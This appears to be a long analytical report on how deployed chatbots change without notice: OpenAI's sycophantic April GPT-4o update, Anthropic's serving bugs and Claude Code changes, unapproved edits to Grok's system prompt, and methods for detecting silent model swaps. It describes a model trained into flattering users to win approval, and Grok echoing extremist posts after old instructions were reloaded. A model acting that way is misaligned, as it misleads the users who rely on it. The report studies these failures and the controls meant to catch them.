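For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also trained the model on fresher data and changed how it used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

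Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the model can give either a candid answer or a flattering one.

| | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training favours the candid answer as long as user ratings make up less than a third of the total weight. Above a third, it favours the flattering answer, even though the main signal still scores that answer lower. Near the threshold, a small change in the weights is enough to change which answer training favours.

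Some evidence suggests that ratings deserve less of the blame. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage of three models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. Before training on people's preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

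GPT-4o may likewise have been fairly sycophantic before OpenAI added the ratings, which would fit what Altman wrote about the earlier update. But OpenAI was explaining why one version was worse than the last, while the study mainly concerns where sycophancy begins, so the ratings are still a plausible cause of the April increase. How much they contributed is uncertain because OpenAI did not report retraining the model with only the ratings removed.

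### What the tests showed and who objected

Engineers had built many candidates for the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users, and one candidate, known as HH, stood out.

| Check before release | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on stored prompts | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
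| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B tests | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in use | Some found it "slightly off" |
| Sycophancy test | Not part of the release process | None |

OpenAI's researchers were already working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that a new version had to pass. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they were unlikely to catch sycophancy because they mostly checked whether a model would help people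 with bad intentions. A sycophantic model often harms the user, who may only want advice.

The two sources disagree about how specific the experts' warnings were. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

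Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem among themselves but did not record it as a test result. The difference matters because a manager can do little with the comment that a model feels off. If the comment is that the model praises everything, someone could easily check it by giving fifty bad ideas to the old and new models and counting how often each approves.

OpenAI decided to launch the update because of positive signals from users. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw it, but neither OpenAI nor the New York Times reporters name the person who made the final decision.

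OpenAI's decision to release the update despite its testers' concerns was easier to defend at the time than it looks now. Companies run tests partly because experts' impressions are unreliable, and a company that let any uneasy tester stop a release would release very little. The programmer Willison (2025) still thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trials overrule the experts. I see the mistake slightly differently. OpenAI could have waited a few days and built a test for what the testers had noticed, instead of either ignoring them or abandoning the update. It has not explained why the update could not wait.

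### Why a worse model got better scores

OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used thumbs-up ratings to help judge it, so the A/B tests were not an independent check on the training. A good result showed that users approved of the new version more, but not whether its answers were better or just more flattering. The other measures had the same weakness, because flattery can also win a side-by-side comparison and bring people back the next day. Earlier research summarised by Yang and colleagues found that people often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer.

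Choosing the highest-scoring version from several candidates makes this worse. Suppose a version's score is the sum of its usefulness and its flattery. A version with 70 points for usefulness and 5 for flattery scores 75, so it loses to one with 66 and 12, which scores 78. The more candidates a company tries, the more likely it is that a less useful version wins because it flatters more.

Another problem was that OpenAI, by its own first account, focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who is told that quitting their job is brave may click thumbs-up that evening and regret the decision a month later, after the trial has counted the click. Averages also hide severe but rare harm, such as when the model encourages a person who is losing touch with reality.

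A larger trial would only have measured users' approval more precisely. OpenAI needed to measure something other than approval, for instance by asking people who had not taken part in the conversations to judge whether the answers were candid.

JPMorgan also gave a favourable number more weight than a doubt. Its reviewers distrusted the spreadsheets, but the new VaR figure ended the limit breach, and the bank went ahead. JPMorgan replaced the measure, whereas OpenAI changed the working model and judged it by measures that could not detect the fault. No one at OpenAI is known to have changed a test so that HH would pass. OpenAI also reversed its decision in days, while the bank took more than three months. One reason is that hundreds of millions of people could see the chatbot's answers, but few could see how the bank calculated its VaR.

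### Customers on an alias and customers on a snapshot

ChatGPT users could not stay on the earlier version, but developers who built on OpenAI's API had more choice. Willison explained in early 2025 that the alias chatgpt-4o-latest gave developers the model then used in ChatGPT, at twice the ordinary GPT-4o price for input text. When OpenAI released GG in March, it moved the alias to the new version and promised a dated model "in the coming weeks", so customers who insisted on a snapshot had to wait for the improvements.

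In April, customers were better off using a dated GPT-4o snapshot than the alias. OpenAI's release note did not mention the API, but The Decoder reported after the rollback that the alias still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model. If the alias had followed ChatGPT throughout, a business using it would have received the flattering version and lost it again within about five days, without changing its own code. A customer on a dated snapshot would have seen neither change. OpenAI suggested its new GPT-4.1 models for customers who wanted more stability.

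A snapshot can still be sycophantic. If OpenAI had released GG as a dated model, GG would have stayed sycophantic for as long as customers used it.

When OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" later in 2025, developers were still unsure which products the update covered. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone about to launch a product built on GPT-5 asked whether the change applied only to ChatGPT.

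OpenAI has since become clearer about this. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), its announcement of an August 2026 update, specified that the new version was only for ordinary chats. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, and its Work product kept the old version, but both versions were called GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has done since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to:

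- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good
- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- announce even subtle updates, with an explanation of their known limitations.

It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, but only "in some cases", which is too loose a promise to check.

OpenAI acted quickly on the sycophancy tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model in August, gives sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

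These are large improvements, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced both the training scores and the test results, the model may have partly learned to satisfy that grader, much as the April version had learned to satisfy users. OpenAI did not say whether it used different graders.

Outside tests are useful for that reason. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared current models and found Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least sycophantic, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the middle, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro among the most sycophantic. Many of the models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than workplace ones, so a company that tested only workplace questions could underestimate the problem.

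OpenAI has not published sycophancy results consistently. *GPT-5.6* (2026), its safety report for the August 2026 update, has no section on sycophancy, although the company advertised that the new version would correct users when agreeing with them wasn't useful. OpenAI may still run its sycophancy test internally, but customers cannot compare the results.

OpenAI's record on announcing updates is also mixed. It now regularly posts notes about small changes in tone, such as one in March 2026 that reduced teaser phrases like "You'll never believe…". But that note and a May note on a style change list improvements and no known limitations. Users also get much less warning of a change in behaviour than of a model's retirement. In May 2026, OpenAI gave 30 to 90 days' notice before removing two old models from ChatGPT, while the style change took effect when it was announced.

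OpenAI has published some information about its updates weeks after releasing them. In October 2025 it announced an update for users in distress on the day of release but published the safety results 24 days later, in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). On 10 January 2026 it reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at two settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. By mistake it also reduced the time at the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more thorough answers. The release notes list both the intended and the mistaken reductions under an entry dated 4 February, when OpenAI corrected the mistake.

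In August 2026, users on OpenAI's forum complained that ChatGPT was giving them a smaller model than the one they had selected. OpenAI replied in the thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* that it may temporarily limit access to certain models because of activity on an account, and that it could not give details. A paying customer may therefore lose access to a model without learning exactly why, though the reply doesn't confirm each user's complaint.

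The promise to block launches is the hardest to check, since companies rarely announce a model they decided not to release, but there are some good signs. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that could block even internal use (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

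A later release suggests that a poor result on a behaviour test does not necessarily stop a launch. In October 2025 Turley told employees that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In November OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on offline tests of mental health and emotional reliance. Early trials with users also pointed to more emotional reliance, though with low statistical confidence. There is no evidence that the memo influenced the release, but it shows that a company may be under pressure to increase use when it decides how to act on such results.

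The August 2026 update is a clearer case. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke OpenAI's safety policy, compared with 3.3% for the previous ChatGPT model, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that it had seen no increase in undesirable answers in trials with real users.

OpenAI had some reasons to go ahead. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. The new model also made far fewer factual errors, and it did better on the self-harm test than the version ChatGPT had used in May. But the trials with users were weak evidence of safety. OpenAI had warned in the GPT-5.1 report that such trials are small and harmful answers are rare, which leaves wide margins of error. A trial may include too few conversations about self-harm to detect even a threefold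 increase in harmful answers.

OpenAI promised to keep monitoring the model and to investigate why the offline and online results differed, as it had in almost the same words when it released GPT-5.3 Instant in March. Publishing the bad result was an improvement on April 2025, when the company had no test that could have produced one. But OpenAI launched the model in August despite having committed, after the GPT-4o affair, to block launches on such evidence "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

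## Changes to serving software and system prompts at Anthropic and xAI

The GPT-4o update gave ChatGPT users a newly trained model. A chatbot can change just as noticeably while its weights stay the same.

The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, repeating them with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the prompt changes up to 11 July 2025 moved more than half of the answers to the right. Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May prompt, but with an early July prompt it answered that the left had been. It still leaned left on abortion and discrimination after the changes.

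xAI chose those prompts. In other cases, at both xAI and Anthropic, the change was a mistake or the work of one employee acting alone.

### Three faults in Anthropic's serving software

In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains each of them.

| Fault | Models | Period | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
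| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% at the peak |
| Stray characters in answers | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| Most likely word lost | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August to 12 September | Not published |

The first fault was in the router, which began sending some ordinary requests to servers Anthropic was preparing for a version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how the system spreads work across servers, which greatly increased the share of misrouted requests. It reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.

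About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. Even a small misrouting rate can affect that many users. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.992^45 ≈ 0.30). The actual requests were not independent, because once the router had sent a user to the wrong server, it tended to send the follow-up messages there too. One person could therefore have a whole conversation go badly while a colleague noticed nothing.

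Using a snapshot did not protect customers, because the weights had not changed. Their exposure depended more on which company sold them access. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a few Thai or Chinese characters, or code might contain a syntax error.

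The third bug was the hardest to find. To write each token, the software ranks the candidates by probability and chooses among the most likely ones, for example those whose probabilities add up to 99%. On TPUs it found these candidates with a fast, approximate method that sometimes dropped the most likely one. Engineers had expected the method to make mistakes only among the unlikely candidates. If the model gives "Paris" a 97% chance of following "The capital of France is" and the software drops "Paris", it has to choose among candidates that share the remaining 3%.

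Engineers had seen the most likely token disappear before, and in December 2024 they added a workaround for one such case. They later traced a cause to numerical precision. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. Two parts of the calculation could then give different results for which token was most likely. In late August 2025 engineers rewrote this code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been preventing errors from a bug in the approximate method. That bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

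Anthropic fixed the router and rolled back the other two changes. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

### Why users noticed first

Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Small faults are also hard to see in an average score. If a model normally gets 80% of a 1,000-question test right, chance alone commonly moves its score by a point or more. Sending 0.8% of requests to the wrong server would lower the score by less than a point, even if every misrouted answer were wrong.

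The complaints were also confusing because each bug produced different symptoms on different machines. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but at first nobody connected the rise with that day's change to the servers. A timestamped log of every change, shown beside a graph of complaints, would have made the connection much easier to see.

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the work further. They restrict engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not simply read the bad answers. Anthropic thanked users in *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, for the detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

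Afterwards, Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment, and set out to build tools for investigating complaints while protecting users' privacy.

Some engineers outside the company thought the remedy overlooked basic testing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who noticed an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of one piece of code. The criticism is strongest for the third fault, because a test could have compared the approximate method's results with the correct answers from an exact method at many batch sizes, much as a row with known rates would have exposed JPMorgan's formula error. Such a test might still have missed some cases, because the bug appeared or disappeared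 depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind asked whether it was worth the trouble for Anthropic to use three kinds of chip. Each kind needs its own adjustments, and Anthropic has to check any change on all three.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Six months later, users again complained for weeks that Claude had become worse. This time the causes were in the products built around the model, mainly Claude Code. The API was unaffected, so tests of the API would not have found them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes:

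| Date | Change | Reason | Reversal or fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower default for reasoning effort | Long waits that made the program seem frozen | 7 April |
| 26 March | Deletion of old reasoning after an hour's inactivity | Faster, cheaper return to a session | 10 April |
| 16 April | Instruction to write less | The wordiness of a new model, Opus 4.7 | 20 April |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results than high effort but much shorter waits. The company explained the new default in a message inside the program, so the change was not silent. But it misjudged what users wanted. Many preferred better answers and were willing to choose less effort for simple tasks. Users could have switched back, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most stayed on the default. Disclosure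 therefore did little to reduce the effect, and Anthropic took 34 days to reverse the decision.

The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to why it made an edit. Anthropic meant to clear this reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program cleared it again at every later turn. The model had less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices. They probably also used up their usage allowances faster, because each deletion prevented the system from reusing stored work.

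This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal to Anthropic, made it harder to notice. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When it later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code and the other code needed to understand it, Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

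The third change added an instruction to the system prompt to use no more than 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no loss. During the investigation, staff ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one test showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop in performance. They removed it immediately. Testing only the length and tone of answers would not have been enough, because the instruction also affected coding, which a request for brevity seems unlikely to do.

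The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the reports from ordinary variation in feedback.

Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It has built tools that make prompt edits easier to review and audit. It has also promised that more employees will use the exact version customers have, and that changes that might make the model less capable will go out gradually, after a waiting period. These promises are more specific than those of 2025 and would have applied directly to the April edit.

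### Two edits to Grok that nobody had approved

Grok answers questions in public on the social network X, so people saw its mistakes quickly. In February 2025 they found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). He said Musk had not been involved and that xAI reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out.

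Babuschkin also thought the system was "working as it should" because users could see the prompt, which did help them find the edit. But one employee had been able to change what Grok told the public about xAI's owner, and the company learned of it from users.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone at xAI edited the prompt again. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball, video games and television. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photograph from a dog show, asked Grok whether it was true, and got an answer about attacks on farmers. Golbeck concluded that someone had written the response into Grok's instructions, since nearly identical points kept appearing in the answers (Newsday, 2025).

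xAI explained the incident late the next day. It said an employee had made an unauthorised change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, and the edit had "circumvented" it. It did not name the employee or explain how they had got around the review. VentureBeat gives the statement in full, with three promises:

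- xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code.
- It would add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review.
- A team would watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

In February, by xAI's account, the employee hadn't asked anyone. By May there was a review, but people could still bypass it. A rule that can be bypassed mainly restrains those who would have followed it anyway. For approval to be reliable, the system itself has to block a prompt from loading until a second person has approved it.

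### Old instructions in July 2025

xAI deliberately changed Grok's published prompt over the weekend of 4 July. The new version included instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, according to PolitiFact. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the published instruction about politically incorrect claims that day, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports.

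xAI later attributed the posts to instructions other than this one. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's statement that a software update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had accidentally added a set of discontinued instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of a post and reply like a human. xAI tested the instructions separately and concluded that these had led Grok to echo extremist posts in the same thread. They were active for 16 hours before the company switched the bot off.

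xAI seems to have believed this account, since on 15 July it brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. Outsiders had no good way to check it. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the sentence xAI blamed did not appear anywhere in the history of its published prompts. The company was updating that history by hand, and Willison suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. Even that would have helped only if xAI published the complete text that reached the model, including anything other software had added.

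Publishing system prompts has worked better for changes xAI intended to make. When Grok 4 was found to search for Musk's opinions if asked for its own, xAI changed the prompt and posted the edit. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that only two of eight developers, xAI and Anthropic, published system prompts for their main products. Anthropic's published prompts cover its chat apps but not its API. Willison (2026) describes Anthropic as the only major lab still publishing system prompts for its chat products, although xAI still lists a public collection of Grok prompts on GitHub.

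### Intended, accidental and unauthorised changes

These cases fall into three kinds, based on how the version that ran compared with what people had approved. In an intended change with an unforeseen effect, the approved version ran but had an effect its developers had not expected. In an accidental fault, the running system differed from the one they thought they had approved. In an unauthorised edit, someone deployed a change without the required approval.

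| Kind of change | Examples | Most useful control | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended, with an unforeseen effect | Claude Code's effort setting and word limits | Staged release, after broad tests | Slower releases |
| Accidental fault | Anthropic's three bugs of 2025, the deleted reasoning, Grok's old instructions | Continuous testing in production | Computing time, and privacy if staff read conversations |
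| Unauthorised edit | Grok in February and May 2025 | Two-person approval that software enforces | Delay, especially in emergencies |

In a staged release, a company gives a change to a small share of users first and compares them with everyone else. Anthropic could have learned of its mistake with the effort setting from complaints by the first few per cent of users, before the rest had the new default. The word limits would have been harder to catch. Suppose Claude Code normally completes 70% of tasks and an edit lowers this to 67%. Anthropic would need to score about 3,750 tasks with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level. It has enough users for that, but most of them never report whether a task succeeded. The broader tests that eventually exposed the problem were better suited to catching it, and Anthropic could have run them before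 release.

Staging also limits the damage from faults that tests miss. If xAI had applied its July update to only 1% of Grok's replies for the first day, there would have been far fewer offensive posts. But staging delays good changes as much as bad ones. An urgent safety fix may justify skipping the early stages, provided the company then monitors that fix more closely.

Continuous testing of the live system suits accidental faults because they can appear after a change has passed every approval. Much of this testing doesn't require reading anyone's conversations. Anthropic could have counted the short requests that reached servers meant for very long ones, and a rise in requests that could not reuse stored work might have revealed the deleted reasoning. Artificial test questions use computing time but expose no private data. Some faults will still show up only in real conversations, and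 for those a company has to choose between slower diagnosis and giving its staff more access to conversations. Asking users to submit examples is a reasonable compromise, though it relies on them taking the trouble.

A simpler check would have helped with the Grok incidents. Software can hash a prompt's fixed instructions just before they reach the model and compare the result with the hash of the approved version. In July the old instructions would have changed the hash, and the system could have raised an alarm or refused to answer. The same check could have stopped the edit in May, unless the employee could also change the approved hash. Engineers would have to keep the fixed instructions separate from parts that vary, such as the date or the user's post, but no one would need to read the posts.

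Two-person approval usually takes little time, since a colleague can read a few changed lines in minutes. It is more of a burden at 3 a.m. when a chatbot is misbehaving. One solution is to let a single engineer restore the last approved prompt or switch the chatbot off, but require approval for any new wording. The reviewer must also be free to refuse. A second employee's approval can stop a colleague from acting alone, but it is a much weaker safeguard against a change that the head of the company wants.

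## What customers can find out about unannounced changes

Anthropic's engineers took weeks to find the August 2025 faults, even though they could inspect their own servers. Customers can see only the model's answers and whatever the provider publishes.

### A developer's question to Google

In August 2026 a developer asked on Google's forum, in *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, whether Google had replaced the model between 6 July and 6 August without changing its name. The developer also asked whether Google offered a model name that always refers to the same version. The developer's program sends 33 one-second audio clips in each request, and the model returns a category and a score from 0 to 100 for each clip. The settings had been the same since 15 April, but the answers had recently become less consistent. Nobody had replied by 25 August.

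In its documentation, Google promises at least two weeks' notice before it deprecates a preview model, but it doesn't promise that the model behind a preview name will stay the same. According to its changelog, Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026, eleven days after announcing the shutdown, and redirected the old name to gemini-3.1-pro-preview. The changelog lists no change to gemini-3.1-pro-preview itself in July or August.

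Other causes are possible. On 21 July Google deprecated the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The developer had set it to 0 to make answers as repeatable as possible. If Google's servers began ignoring the setting, the answers would have become less consistent even with the same weights, though Google has not said that they did. The recordings may also have changed, since the developer compared answers to "the same kind of audio", not to the same clips. Another user reported a regression in Gemini 3.1 and 3.6 from late July (*Potentital Regression in Gemini 3.6, 3.1 pro*), but that report is unconfirmed too.

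The developer could have saved a few clips in April, along with ten sets of answers to them, and sent the same clips again in August. A clear fall in consistency would have ruled out the audio as the cause, but it would not have shown whether Google had changed the weights, the settings or the servers.

Providers can send requests for a stable model name to a newer model. On 8 October, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, only eight weeks after releasing the older model as ready for production. The changelog entry is dated the same day.

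xAI did this with more names at once. xAI's *Migration Guides* lists eight models that the company retired on 15 May 2026. Their names still work, but newer models answer the requests. Six of the names now lead to grok-4.3, including grok-4-0709, which a customer could easily have taken for a dated snapshot. Requests for the old reasoning models get low reasoning effort unless the customer asks for more, and xAI charges the new model's price.

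Both companies announced these redirects, so customers who read the notices knew about them. xAI points out that redirects keep customers' code working without changes. But a customer who missed the notice now receives answers from a model it has never tested, whereas an error message would have alerted every customer on the first day. Providers could let customers choose in advance whether requests to a retired name should fail or go to the replacement.

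### What sixteen companies disclose

Abraham and Bucknall created the Silent Updates Scorecard to measure how much outsiders can learn about unannounced model changes. They published the first results in August 2026, covering nine providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosting companies, which serve models built by others. The scorecard has 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs and safety evaluations, and four more for hosts.

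One person did all the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access. Each score is linked to a quoted passage. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. At least one count is unclear, because the text gives four of nine providers as documenting changes in a model's behaviour, while the accompanying code gives three.

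The providers earned 44% of the available points on average. Their scores on individual questions are more informative:

| What the provider does | Providers out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Uses version numbers or dates in model names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a fixed version that customers can request | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1, in part |
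| Lets an outsider link the served model to its safety evaluation | 0 |

Most of these companies publish safety tests, but a customer can't confirm that the results describe the model it is using. For example, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the report that connects that snapshot to either set of results.

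Anthropic came closest to showing customers that the model it evaluated is the one they receive. It states that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, and customers can request that snapshot by name through its API. However, some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest scores is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but they don't describe the model that customers receive. Customers who request the snapshot by name also have to trust Anthropic that it is the model responding.

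Providers disclose even less about their chat apps. Of the seven providers that run both an API and a chatbot, none discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses, and only Mistral lists chatbot updates in its developer changelog. Someone who notices odd behaviour in the app therefore can't tell whether to expect it in a product built on the API.

A low score is evidence of poor disclosure, not misconduct, since a provider with no changelog may leave its models unchanged for years. A high score does not guarantee protection either. xAI gets credit for putting dates and version numbers in its model names, but those names did not protect users of grok-4-0709.

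### A name that moves and a hash that cannot

DeepSeek put out ten releases under the alias deepseek-chat in nineteen months, keeping the name so that old software would go on working. If a researcher tested deepseek-chat in May 2024 and published the result under that name, the model behind it had changed nine times by the end of the period. Readers can use DeepSeek's release notes to identify the version tested, provided the researcher recorded the date of the test.

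Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each version of a model by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. A customer can record the hash of the version they test and request the same version a year later. Abraham and Bucknall found no other company in their sample that offers this, and argue that the others could technically do so but choose not to.

A provider can publish a hash of its secret weights file without revealing anything useful about the weights. But customers who don't have the file can't compute the hash themselves, so they have to trust that the server is running the version it is labeled as running. A published hash is therefore good protection against careless updates, but not against a dishonest provider. It also doesn't cover any filter or router that the provider adds outside the hashed package.

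Cryptographic proof would spare customers from having to trust the provider, but it is still too slow for ordinary use. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that one such system takes several minutes to prove a single result from a fairly small model. Customers who want to check for themselves mostly have to rely on statistical methods.

### Tracking the probabilities of the next token

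Language models often give different answers to the same question, so a different answer doesn't by itself show that the model has changed. A statistical test measures how unlikely the new answers would be if the model were unchanged. The test can raise an alarm when nothing has changed, or miss a real change. Making it less sensitive reduces false alarms but causes more misses.

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. These contain much more information than the chosen token alone. If the probability of "Yes" falls from 80% to 70%, the model will probably still answer "Yes", but customers can see the change in the log probabilities.

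Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the log probabilities. These vary slightly even for an unchanged model, partly because the provider's chips process each request together with other customers' requests. They therefore repeat the request and compare averages:

difference = average, over all tokens seen, of |old mean log probability − new mean log probability|

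To check whether chance could explain a difference between the old and new responses, customers can mix the responses, split them at random into two groups, and calculate the difference between the groups. They repeat this many times. If only 1% of the random splits produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Researchers tested a method for detecting model changes on 290 altered versions of five models with published weights, some altered by only a single step of extra training. The method gave a changed model a higher difference score than an unchanged one about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices. A test based on algebra questions achieved 88% and would cost $332.

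The main obstacle to detecting unannounced changes is access to log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (each one model served by one provider) returned them. Providers can also make testing more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

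Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected models with published weights, whose users might have expected the most stability. The researchers found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they tracked. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

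The 37 cases remain unconfirmed after those replies. The method may have detected new chips or serving software, which it can't distinguish from new weights. Detecting changes to serving software is still useful to customers, because such changes caused Anthropic's three faults in 2025.

### Comparing sampled answers

Most APIs return only text, so a test for model changes that works on all of them has to use that text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with few tokens, using prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two tokens.

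The model gives each candidate token a score, and the software converts the scores to probabilities. The odds between two tokens depend on the gap between their scores and on the temperature:

odds = e^(gap / temperature)

If two tokens have equal scores, each appears half the time. Suppose a small update creates a gap of 0.01 between the scores. At a temperature of 1, the odds become about 1.01 to 1, and it would take well over a hundred thousand samples to notice the change. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds become about 22,000 to 1, and the lower-scoring token almost never appears. If one token had already been far ahead, it would have appeared every time both before and after the update, and the test would not have detected the change.

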